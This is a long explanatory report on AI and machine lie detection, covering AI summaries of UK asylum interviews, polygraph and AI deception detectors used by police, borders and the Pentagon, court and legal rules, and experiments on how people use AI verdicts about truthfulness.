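The summary merges two visits into one. If the man said at registration that the men took his brother in November, he now seems to have given two dates for the same event. The summary also omits his doubt about October. If a neighbour's letter puts the first visit in September, he will look wrong about something he seemed sure of. The word "claims" may also make him seem less reliable. An official who checks the transcript can correct all this, but one who relies on the summary may doubt the rest of the man's story.

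The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Specialists checked every AI summary before officials used it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Officials who used the remaining summaries took about 49 minutes to review a transcript, 23 minutes (32%) less than a comparison group.

The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. But officials never saw the rejected summaries, so the pilots couldn't show what happens when someone relies on a bad one. The pilots were also small, with 334 logged cases in the group that had the tool and 95 in the comparison group. Of the 26 officials who answered the main survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The summaries didn't show where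 in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple.

In live use, specialists check only a small sample of the AI summaries. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that, according to official disclosures, specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Open Rights Group puts the share checked between April and July at 0.3%. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so Illingworth estimates the share from the monthly caseload and reaches a similar figure.

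The 22% isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 9% because the criteria differ. A summary now fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores too low for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that measure alone doesn't make it fail. A summary that left out the man's doubt about October could easily pass.

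Norris told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence. The tool could still save them time, since an outline can help someone read 50 pages faster. Illingworth therefore overstates the case in arguing that it can save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But the pilots did not test whether officials read less carefully when they had a summary.

Applicants are the people most likely to notice that an AI summary leaves something out. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary or specifically tell them that it has used AI. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) says there may be a breach of data protection law if applicants can't correct errors in these summaries. Britain's border and immigration inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing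 topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### Looking up the applicant's country

Officials also compare an applicant's story with what they know about the country. If the applicant says a militia was active in his town in October, and the official finds no mention of it, the story may seem implausible.

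Since July 2025, all British asylum officials have had a search assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on each country. In its pilot, officials saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of queries. Of the 39 officials who answered a survey, 79% were confident that it represented the notes accurately. The survey measured officials' trust in the tool, but the Home Office published no error rate for it.

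Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the Home Office is slow to update the notes and that they are already summaries, so the tool produces summaries of summaries. Suppose a detailed report lists raids on three villages. The official note mentions "occasional raids in the east", and the tool describes the region as "largely calm". Each version may describe the region fairly, but the last makes the Syrian man's account sound unlikely. Officials are supposed to open the full note, which would tell them about the raids but not which villages were raided.

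Austria's asylum authority uses commercial products such as Perplexity and Copilot to research applicants' home countries and is testing its own chatbot. Adensamer and Jung warn that language models can invent facts, and that nobody can properly review a decision that contains undisclosed machine-written text. An applicant confronted with an invented fact about their home town can only contradict it, and the official may take that as another sign of lying.

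### What 273 Danish decisions show

Language models can also help researchers study past asylum decisions. In Denmark, rejected applicants automatically get an appeal to the Refugee Appeals Board, which has published more than 10,000 short decisions. To study whether the board treats applicants consistently, researchers need to know when it believed them, and reading every decision themselves would take too long.

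Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, tested whether models could label the board's written decisions as containing a positive credibility assessment, a negative one or none. The models did not judge the applicants themselves.

Two experts in refugee law labelled 273 decisions. They worked out their rules together on 73, then labelled the other 200 separately and disagreed on four. Their agreement score was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

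The task is difficult because the board doesn't always state whether it believes someone. In one case it accepted that a 16-year-old Somali girl had never been to Somalia, didn't speak the language and had no family there. It never wrote that she was credible, but the experts counted its acceptance of these facts as a positive assessment.

The researchers tried 21 open models, which anyone can download, with 30 prompts. They then ran the 15 most promising combinations on the 200 test decisions. All 15 agreed on the right answer for 72% of the decisions, and the majority was right on 96%. One of the experts reviewed the majority's eight mistakes and considered four acceptable, two understandable and two unacceptable. In more than half of the eight, the majority had confused a positive assessment with a negative one.

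Every combination of model and prompt made at least one unacceptable mistake, and each found a credibility assessment at least once where the experts had found none. In one such case, the board had assessed a relative's credibility rather than the applicant's. Changing the prompt could affect the label for an individual decision more than changing the model did. The models were fairly small so that researchers could run them offline on sensitive files. Larger models may well do better.

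Past asylum decisions are poor labels for training a credibility tool, because a board can refuse asylum without disbelieving the applicant. In the Danish data, the board upheld 199 rejections but disbelieved the applicant in only 132 of them. In 27 it believed the applicant and still refused asylum, as it might if it thought the danger at home was too small. In the other 40 it made no credibility assessment. If a developer labelled everyone who won as honest and everyone who lost as a liar, one in three of the "liar" labels would be wrong even as a record of what the board thought.

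Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that in 41.5% of cases the outcome contradicted the credibility assessment or there was no assessment. But by their own counts, this was true of 83 of the 273 decisions, or 30%. They may have mistakenly divided by the 200 test decisions, since 83 is exactly 41.5% of 200.

A tool trained on case outcomes could learn to treat an applicant's country as a sign of lying because the board considers that country safe. Training it on the board's credibility assessments instead would avoid this, but those assessments still record only whom the board believed, not who was telling the truth.

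### Are these tools worth using?

The best argument for the British tools is speed. If the savings from both pilots can be added together, the tools free about an hour of an official's time per case. Faster decisions would help honest applicants, whose memories would have less time to change. But saving that hour shortens the wait only if a shortage of officials' time is delaying cases, and a wrong refusal can lead to an appeal that takes most of a year.

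Consistency is a weaker argument for using AI. Giving every official the same kind of summary and the same country information might make decisions depend less on who handles the case. But it would also spread the same mistakes to every case, including any bias against a nationality like those in the experiments with Chinese authors. Hertz and colleagues add that refugee law requires estimating small risks for individuals, which current models are poorly suited to do.

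Two fairly inexpensive changes could make the British summaries safer. Links to the transcript would let officials check each statement, and showing applicants the summary would let them point out what is missing.

AI seems more useful for checking officials than for checking applicants. Hertz and colleagues suggest software that alerts officials to an unusual run of rejections, asks them to consider other explanations, or searches for translation errors. In Canada, *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used language models to extract information from refugee decisions, and people reviewed the results. On one question about court records, two models agreed in all 200 cases, although both could have made the same mistake.

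An audit can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a single case. If a model misreads 4% of decisions at random, the averages over thousands of cases will hardly change. But if most of its mistakes concern one nationality, they could hide a real bias or suggest one that doesn't exist, so experts would need to check a sample of decisions from each group.

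## Where have police, security agencies and courts used or barred machine lie detection?

Police and security agencies have tried machine lie detection on travellers, benefit claimants, people who report robberies and their own staff. Several gave it up, and few measured how often it flagged honest people as liars. Most American courts exclude polygraph results unless both sides agree to admit them, and some courts forbid judges to use AI to assess evidence. The EU's AI Act doesn't ban lie detectors in policing or at borders but requires safeguards, which lawmakers have provisionally agreed to postpone until December 2027. US federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

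### From a racing pulse to a verdict

Face and voice tools are meant to detect lies from changes in the body, which takes a longer chain of inference than classifying the words in a transcript. Lying has to cause some mental state, such as fear or extra mental effort, and that state has to produce an involuntary change in the pulse, face, eyes or voice. A sensor has to pick up the change, and software or an examiner then has to infer the lie from it.

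Inferring deception from bodily changes is the weakest step in lie detection, because grief or fear can cause the same changes in an honest person. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, whom New Jersey police accused of a knifepoint robbery in 2006. He offered to take a polygraph test to clear his name. His mother died just before the test, and he failed it. At his trial, the police lieutenant who had tested him called the machine a reliable "truth indicator" and testified that he had never known it to show deception in someone who turned out to be honest. The jury convicted Mervilus, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2011 because misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury, and a second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes.

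The polygraph may have recorded his pulse and breathing accurately, but the examiner mistook his distress for deceit. An examiner can make this mistake for years without finding out, because guilty people who pass the test rarely admit their guilt later, and some innocent people confess after failing it.

Newer tools replace the polygraph's straps with cameras and microphones but still infer lying from bodily reactions. EyeDetect, from the US company Converus, measures whether the pupils widen, as they are supposed to with the mental effort of lying. A kiosk from Discern Science combines facial movements with stress in the voice. Both companies claim about 85% accuracy. Nobody had independently replicated Discern's results by 2020. A psychologist on Converus's own advisory board told MIT Technology Review that he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until other researchers had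 replicated its results.

Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told the magazine that software might well read facial expressions better than people do, but that psychologists don't agree on whether any expression is associated with deception. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the US government spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on training airport staff to spot suspicious passengers, partly from fleeting facial expressions, without scientific validation that this would work.

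Voice stress analysis has an even worse record. It assumes that lying causes stress and that stress changes the pitch of the voice or adds tiny tremors to it. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, cite a test in which one such program caught only 15% of liars. They call that worse than chance, but nobody can tell without also knowing how often the program flagged truthful people as liars.

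JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called the method "useless". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the group joked that a cardboard box covered in foil would be much cheaper and could still make people more truthful if they believed it was a lie detector. Agencies may value real machines for the same reason. But a machine can frighten some people into honesty without being able to detect lies, and this effect doesn't make its results more reliable.

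### Silent Talker and the border guard on the screen

Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University developed Silent Talker in the early 2000s. They accepted that no single movement shows that someone is lying, but hoped a neural network could find combinations of small movements that do. Jim O'Shea, one of the developers, told MIT Technology Review that "we don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one". Janet Rothwell, who trained the first version, said it failed if the speaker wore glasses.

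The EU later gave €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a project meant to speed up land border crossings for travellers from outside the EU. Before the trip, a traveller would sit at a webcam while an animated border guard asked questions such as "What is in your case?" Software derived from Silent Talker would score the answers, and a human guard would question anyone it flagged.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday things and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false identity, and an accomplice hid a forbidden item in their luggage, such as seeds or soap powder standing in for drugs. The software cut the video into one-second pieces, measured 38 features in each, and scored each piece from −1 (honest) to +1 (deceptive).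 It then averaged the scores for each answer and classified the answer as a lie if the average was 0.05 or more, as truthful if it was −0.05 or less, and as unknown otherwise.

The network was about 96% accurate when its training data included other seconds of video from the same people. On people it had never seen, accuracy fell to 75.55% for honest volunteers and 73.66% for liars. Each volunteer was in either the honest or the lying group, so the network could have done well in the first test just by recognising faces.

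The lower figures come from at most 18 people, in nine pairs of one honest volunteer and one liar. Individual scores ranged from 10% to 100%. If the software had judged each person by the majority of their results, it would have been right on 13 of the 18, wrong on three and undecided on two. The margin of error on that accuracy rate is roughly 20 percentage points either way.

The software could also have used the volunteers' sex to guess who was lying. Seven of the 10 women were in the lying group, compared with 10 of the 22 men, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that sex was one of the 38 features. A program that called every woman a liar and every man honest would have been right about 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%. Researchers found the same weakness in the widely used collection of trial videos. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance among their volunteers might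 have affected their results and that they had too little training data.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that even with the same accuracy at a real border, only 13.69% of the software's flags would be correct if 5% of travellers lied.

The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021) reports that the project tested the system on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, in a trial that ended in 2019. The European Commission promoted it as a "success story" in 2018. After an outcry from politicians and activists, a spokesperson described it as a purely theoretical research project.

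Patrick Breyer, a critic of the project, asked the European Commission about the results while he was a member of the European Parliament. According to his *iBorderCtrl*, the Commission had to admit that the project had not evaluated what share of people the software classified as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. Anyone deciding whether to use the software would need these basic facts, and the border trial was the obvious chance to collect them.

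Breyer also sued for the project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court gave him access to general discussion of the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology. But to protect commercial interests, it let the developers keep the details of their own system secret, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* summarises the appeal, in which the Court of Justice refused him full access on 7 September 2023. Neither court ruled on whether border guards could lawfully use the software.

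### Robbery reports and benefit claims

Spain's National Police used VeriPol, software that analysed the text of robbery reports and estimated the probability that the person had invented the crime, for instance to claim insurance money for a lost phone. Its developers trained it on 1,122 reports, just over half of them false, and reported about 91% accuracy in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2018. In a 2017 pilot in Murcia and Málaga, officers questioned people whose reports the software had flagged. According to the developers, more than 80% of those reports turned out to be false.

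That pilot was closer to real use than most research on deception classifiers, but it has a serious weakness because the officers knew that the software had flagged the report when they questioned the person. This may have made them press harder. Some honest victims might withdraw a complaint under such pressure, and the case would then count as a success for the software. An officer also normally writes up the complaint, so the software may pick up the officer's habits as well as the complainant's words. The Spanish news organisation Civio reported in 2025 that the police had stopped using VeriPol in October 2024 because its results had no validity in court.

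Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested voice analysis on benefit claimants for three years, spent £2.4 million and concluded that it wasn't useful, according to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik. Linguists who examined the product had found no scientific support for the manufacturer's claims. A claimant who fears losing her income may well sound stressed on the phone, whether or not she is lying.

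Companies have continued to sell lie detection technology despite such failures. Nemesysco, an Israeli company that sells AI voice analysis, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that police in New York and sheriffs in the Midwest used its technology to interview suspects.

### The Pentagon's plans for a new polygraph

The US government relies on polygraphs far more than most other governments do, especially to vet people who handle secrets. A guest in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) conceded that the machine measures physiology, not truth, but said that agencies had no other tool. He expected AI to produce a better one.

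The Pentagon's vetting agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, wants to build an AI lie detector. Its 2027 budget request includes $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, with $6.42 million in the first year (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). The plans include sensors that take readings without touching the person, and machine learning to score the readings. The agency would use the results to vet staff and to look for insider threats, meaning people who might misuse their access.

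The Intercept (2015) described RED-FLAG, a US Army project to build a remote lie detector that could monitor people's pores without their knowledge. It never got past development. In 2023 the Pentagon picked two companies to build new prototypes. One would measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other would track head movement, skin temperature and pores.

The agency has also tested EyeDetect on personnel in specialised training, with mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. It still went on to commission its own scoring algorithm. As of 2025, the directives that govern security clearances did not authorise anyone to use eye-movement scores as evidence.

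An earlier call for proposals, quoted by DefenseScoop, required new sensors to be "validated against current CA [credibility assessment] measures". If the current measure is the polygraph, a sensor could pass by matching its results, even when the polygraph wrongly classifies a grieving man as a liar. A sound test would compare the new tool's results with known facts about who was lying.

By October 2026 the agency had publicly narrowed its plans. Slides showed that as of July it was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a statement the agency issued on 30 September, after Defense News asked about criticism of these tools. The agency said its current work to modernise the polygraph did not involve generative AI, language models, facial coding, micro-expressions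 or voice analysis, though it would monitor such methods.

The statement did not mention other models in the slides, which were meant to detect "deceptive speech" in what people say and write. It also did not rule out remote pulse readings or automated scoring, which are central to the budget request. Congress had not approved the money when Stanciuc wrote about it in late September.

Officials may also use polygraphs to discourage people from talking to the press. About 50 officers on the Joint Staff had taken polygraph tests by September 2026, amid a hunt for leaks. George Maschke, a former Army interrogator who failed a polygraph and now campaigns against them, says officials have used the tests on and off since the 1990s to scare sources away from reporters (AM 590 The Answer, *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*).

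### Why courts keep the polygraph out

In 1923 a court in Washington, DC, excluded the result of an early lie detector test based on blood pressure because the method lacked general acceptance among scientists. Most US courts still exclude polygraph results unless both sides agree to admit them, although New Mexico is more permissive. German courts don't accept them as evidence.

The leading US case is *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine, wanted to show a military court a polygraph result that supported his denial. Military rules excluded all polygraph results, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban, finding no scientific consensus that the polygraph was reliable. Four of the nine justices also wrote that "the jury is the lie detector", and worried that jurors would give too much weight to an expert's opinion of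 a witness's honesty.

Mervilus's first trial shows that this worry is realistic. But a total ban also keeps out evidence that could help an innocent defendant. JASON concluded that the polygraph does well above chance when the questions concern a specific incident, whereas people who judge by demeanour barely beat chance, so it may seem odd to exclude the polygraph and let jurors rely on demeanour.

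But jurors also hear cross-examination and see phone records, so they don't have to choose between the polygraph and their own impressions. They may neglect both if an expert testifies that the defendant lied. A defendant can also take several tests privately and disclose only the one he passes.

The same reasoning would probably exclude most AI lie detectors. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a broader draft rule on machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Judges would have to check such evidence against the standards for expert testimony, including whether it came from reliable methods and enough data. A deception classifier would be hard to admit under this rule if its accuracy were unknown for the kind of statement in question.

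These rules only govern what a court hears. Police can still use a failed test to pressure a suspect, and if he confesses, the prosecution may be able to use the confession even though it couldn't have used the test.

### Judges who use AI themselves

Rules about what the parties may submit would not stop a judge from consulting a model privately, and courts have begun to address this in guidance for judges. In New South Wales, guidelines that accompany the Supreme Court's 2025 rules on generative AI bar judges from using it to assess or analyse evidence before they give their reasons. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy that bars its district courts from using AI to reach any judgment or finding, and those findings often include whether a witness lied.

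The guidance for England and Wales, which the judiciary updated in 2025, is looser. It accepts that AI may help to summarise text, advises against using it for legal analysis and leaves judges personally responsible for whatever they issue. But a summary can contain an implicit credibility judgment, as the British asylum tools show. A judge who asked a model to summarise two witness statements could therefore follow the guidance and still be influenced by a summary that made one witness seem more believable.

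These restrictions don't make judges any better than other people at spotting lies. The better argument for them is that a judge has to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. A language model can give reasons too, but they may not be what determined its verdict, and the losing side may never learn that the judge used a model.

### Finding a contradiction is not rating a witness

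Some courtroom software looks for conflicts between a witness's testimony and the other evidence, without judging whether the witness is honest. This could save a great deal of work, because the record of a complex case can run to ten thousand pages. Stanford Law School's *Detecting Deceptive Behavior in Court Hearings and Cross-Examinations* describes a system in development that searches the record for evidence that supports or conflicts with a witness's statements and shows lawyers the results.

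For the shop assistant who witnessed a robbery, such a system could show her statement that the man came in at 8:30 beside the camera recording from 8:50. A lawyer can check both in a minute and easily see if the software has misread the time. The comparison also leaves open why the times differ, and the reason here was an honest mistake. Software that rated her as 70% likely to be lying would give the lawyer nothing to check, and it would be wrong about her even though it had detected a real discrepancy.

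The Stanford project aims both to find conflicting evidence and to detect deceptive behaviour, including active lies, omissions and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Documents can show that a witness left something out, but they can rarely show that she did so to deceive. Detecting deception therefore requires a judgment about her intentions that finding conflicting evidence does not.

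Software that looks for contradictions in testimony can be unfair too. If one side has thousands of emails in the record and the other has few, the software will find more contradictions in the testimony of the first side's witnesses. It may also miss evidence that supports a witness, or treat a transcription error as a change of story.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Several of these uses relate to credibility judgments. Developers and users of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight.

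| Use of AI | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| "Polygraphs or similar tools" used by or for police, migration, asylum or border authorities | High-risk |
| Evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions | High-risk |
| Helping authorities examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including the reliability of evidence | High-risk |
| Helping a court to research and interpret facts and law | High-risk |
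| Inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk if legal |

A revived iBorderCtrl would fall under the first entry, so the Act would regulate it rather than forbid it. Other EU or national law may still prohibit a tool that the Act classes as high-risk. A tool like VeriPol would probably count as evaluating evidence, even though it analyses only text.

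The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. An intention to deceive seems to fit that definition, so a face-reading lie detector would probably be high-risk even in private use. A private insurer that runs typed claims through a deception classifier seems to fall outside all these entries, because typed words aren't biometric data and an insurer isn't a public authority. The same seems true of a law firm that uses a contradiction finder to prepare a civil case.

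The workplace ban has applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but on 7 May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The legal scholar Johari objects that asylum authorities are meanwhile adopting more AI, including tools that summarise testimony, with no binding requirement under the Act that the tools be accurate. He argues that the authorities must still keep an accurate record of what applicants said, because without one they can't comply with refugee law, which forbids sending people back to danger.

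### Lie detectors at work

By the 1970s, millions of American workers in private companies were taking regular polygraph tests. Congress ended most of this testing in 1988 with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, or using the results of one. The law's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on a person's honesty.

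There are exceptions for security firms, for companies that handle controlled drugs, and for employees whom an employer reasonably suspects of theft or similar losses. These exceptions allow only polygraphs, so a security firm that may polygraph an applicant may not use a voice stress analyser instead. Government employers are exempt altogether, which is why the Pentagon can test its own staff and police departments in Salt Lake City and Columbus, Georgia, could use EyeDetect on job applicants.

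The law predates AI interviews, and it isn't clear how far it covers them. A camera and software that score an applicant's honesty from her face closely resemble a "similar device", but a language model that reads her written answers fits less easily into a definition based on machines that measure the body.

Massachusetts has a broader ban, which covers written examinations as well as devices when they are used to detect deception or check a person's honesty. The law also requires employers' job applications to include a notice of the ban. Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS, relied on this law in a class action. CVS had asked applicants to record video interviews on HireVue's platform, with questions such as what integrity meant to them. Baker alleged that software analysed applicants' expressions and voices and that CVS used the results to help judge their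 honesty, without giving the required notice.

A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024, finding only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed. The parties settled later that year, so the court did not decide whether software that scores integrity from a video interview is a lie detector. An employer could argue that such software measures a personality trait rather than the truth of any particular answer.

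## Do people judge truthfulness better with an AI's advice?

Most rules for AI lie detection leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but in experiments so far people rarely catch them. Advice from a good classifier can make people more accurate than they would be alone, but they are usually still less accurate than the classifier, mainly because they reject its judgments that someone is lying. They can also trust an inaccurate classifier too much, especially if they don't know how often it is wrong.

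### A machine's verdict makes accusing easier

The most informative experiment is in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people to describe a real weekend plan and then to pass off someone else's plan as their own, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the lie. A BERT model trained on these statements correctly classified 66.9% of statements that were not in its training data. It labelled 81% of the false statements as lies, but also 47% of the true ones.

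Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group had no software, and another saw its verdict automatically. Two more groups could buy the verdict for £0.05, but in one of these groups, everyone who tried to buy it got a refund instead. The table gives the results, with detection and false accusation rates calculated from the published figures.

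| Who judged | Statements called lies | Detection rate | False accusation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without software | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| People who could ask but never got a verdict | 23% | 22% | 25% | 48% |
| People who could buy the verdict | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| People who saw the verdict automatically | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Software alone | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

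Without software, people made few accusations even though they knew half the writers were lying. When the software showed them its verdict automatically, their accuracy rose by ten points, and nearly all the extra accusations were correct. When people had to buy the verdict, accusations rose just as much, but accuracy stayed close to chance.

Only about a third of people asked for the software's verdict. The verdict was worth about 8p in expected winnings, more than it cost, but they didn't know how accurate the software was. People asked more often if they thought the software was better than they were, or that it rarely made false accusations. How guilty they expected to feel about a wrong accusation made no difference to whether they asked.

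When the AI's verdict was "lie", participants who had bought it accused the writer 85% of the time, compared with 40% for those who received it automatically. Both groups usually accepted a verdict of "honest".

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that software makes accusing someone of lying less risky for the accuser. Suppose a manager tells an employee that she doesn't believe his excuse for missing a deadline. If she is wrong, she has insulted him and is responsible for it. But if a classifier had labeled the excuse a lie, she could put some of the blame on the software.

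The experiment supports this explanation only in part. The buyers don't seem to have been much more suspicious than other people already. Among people who never got a verdict, those who had asked for one accused 28% of writers and those who hadn't accused 21%, a gap that could be chance. But people who got a verdict automatically had the same excuse for accusing someone, and most of them seem to have ignored the verdict. If a third of that group had acted like the buyers and the rest like people who never asked, they would have accused 40% of the writers the software called liars and 15% of the others, close to the actual 40% and 13%. So trust in the software probably matters as well as blame. On this account, the two groups should also have been equally accurate, so the six-point gap between them may be mostly luck.

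### People who overrule the software

People may notice things that a classifier misses. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, give the example of a traveller who says she will take the London tube from Stansted Airport. A reader may know that the tube doesn't go there, but a program that counts words doesn't have that information.

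They tested this with 325 statements about people's plans for the coming week, half of them false, and 586 judges. Each judge moved a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For two groups, the slider started at the software's score. One group could move it anywhere, and the other could move it by no more than ten points. The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates.

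| Who decided | Detection rate | False accusation rate | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if 10% were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 76% | 40% | 69% | 62% |
| People alone | 24% | 22% | 50% | 73% |
| People free to overrule the software | 25% | 24% | 51% | 71% |
| People limited to ten points | 60% | 26% | 67% | 73% |

People who were free to overrule the software did no better than people who never saw its score. Both groups' verdicts matched the software's on 47% of the statements, so seeing the score had almost no effect on people's verdicts.

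Whether people made the judgments worse depends partly on how common lies are. If only one statement in ten were a lie, people would make fewer mistakes than the software, because they accuse fewer honest people. But their accusations would be almost worthless as evidence, because they accuse liars and honest people at about the same rate (a likelihood ratio of about 1.0, compared with 1.9 for the software). Raising the software's threshold is a better way to reduce false accusations, because its verdicts would still help distinguish lies from truths. The ten-point limit had a similar effect. People mostly used it to move scores towards "truthful", which spared some honest writers and let some liars through, but barely changed how well the two could be told apart.

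Loconte and colleagues later gave 373 people the statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, half of which contained embedded lies. The classifier was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy at 54% or 89% and tell people which it was. They measured how often a randomly chosen lie got a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen honest statement. The better classifier alone scored 90%, but people using its advice scored 76%. People using the weaker classifier scored 57% and the classifier alone scored 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

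People's ratings were furthest from the classifier's verdict when it confidently accused someone of lying. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations, and Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, attributes it to a reluctance to call people liars. But someone who ignored the classifier and rated most statements as probably honest would produce the same pattern, because a confident accusation is furthest on the scale from "probably honest". Accusations in this experiment also had no consequences for anyone.

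Overconfidence probably played a part. People who knew the classifier was 89% accurate rated themselves about level with it, averaging 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). Those who rated themselves higher also departed further from its verdicts.

### Trusting a bad adviser

In other experiments, people relied on advice they should have ignored. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts from the 1950s game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Readers guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

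GPT-4 correctly judged 56% of a larger collection of transcripts. The researchers chose five for each group of readers so that GPT-4's advice was right on one, two or three of them. Half of the 545 readers knew how accurate their advice was. The table shows readers' approximate accuracy before and after the advice.

| Adviser's accuracy | Readers who didn't know it | Readers who knew it |
|---|---|---|
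| 20% | 31% before, 26% after | 25% before, 25% after |
| 40% | 40% before, 38% after | 42% before, 44% after |
| 60% | 38% before, 48% after | 36% before, 46% after |

Readers expected GPT-4 to be right about three times in five, whichever adviser they had. Those who didn't know its accuracy switched to its guess on 22% to 25% of transcripts. They switched too often with the worst adviser, which lowered their accuracy by five points, and too rarely with the best, since adopting all its guesses would have given them 60% accuracy. Readers who were told the adviser's accuracy avoided the loss with the worst adviser but still didn't make full use of the best one.

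Each adviser had its own set of five transcripts, and the set on which GPT-4 did worst was also the hardest for people. The exact gains and losses might therefore differ with other transcripts.

### What makes people follow advice

**Stated accuracy.** Telling people the software's accuracy helped in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, and Loconte and colleagues' judges followed the 89% classifier more closely than the 54% one. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found no advantage in revealing an AI's accuracy to people who were deciding whether two photographs showed the same face. People can use an overall accuracy figure to decide how far to trust the software in general, but not to identify which of its verdicts are wrong. They can also trust the software too much if its accuracy was measured on easier material than the case in front of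 them.

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed people clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. Almost all say they will split, but 46% choose to steal. Software classified 66% of contestants correctly, while viewers were correct for 54%.

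In a second experiment, the researchers flagged four of the 20 clips in which the software considered stealing very likely or very unlikely. Three in four flags were correct. Viewers who saw the flag before the clip on average put the chance of stealing at 65% for contestants flagged as likely to steal and 27% for those flagged as unlikely to, a gap of 38 points. The gap was 16 points when the flag came after the clip, and 6 points for the same clips without flags. For contestants flagged as likely to steal, viewers' accuracy was 61% with an early flag, 47% with a late one and 41% with none.

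Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the effect of the flag's timing to confirmation bias. Someone who sees the flag first looks for signs that support it, while someone who sees it later has already formed an opinion. An early flag is therefore useful only if it is usually right. An official who sees "likely lie" before reading an interview may treat every hesitation as further evidence, when it seemed suspicious only because of the flag. The contestant's age was also one of the features the software relied on most, so viewers who followed a flag were partly judging contestants by age.

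The same paper reviews research in other fields and finds that people tend to follow advice they receive early. In one legal experiment, 79% of participants agreed with an expert system that was wrong. By contrast, restaurant inspectors who had already ranked the places they wanted to visit largely ignored an algorithm's ranking. American judges who received risk scores after conviction changed some of their sentencing practices, but the scores had no net effect on how many people they imprisoned or for how long. These settings differ in many ways besides timing, so the pattern is only suggestive.

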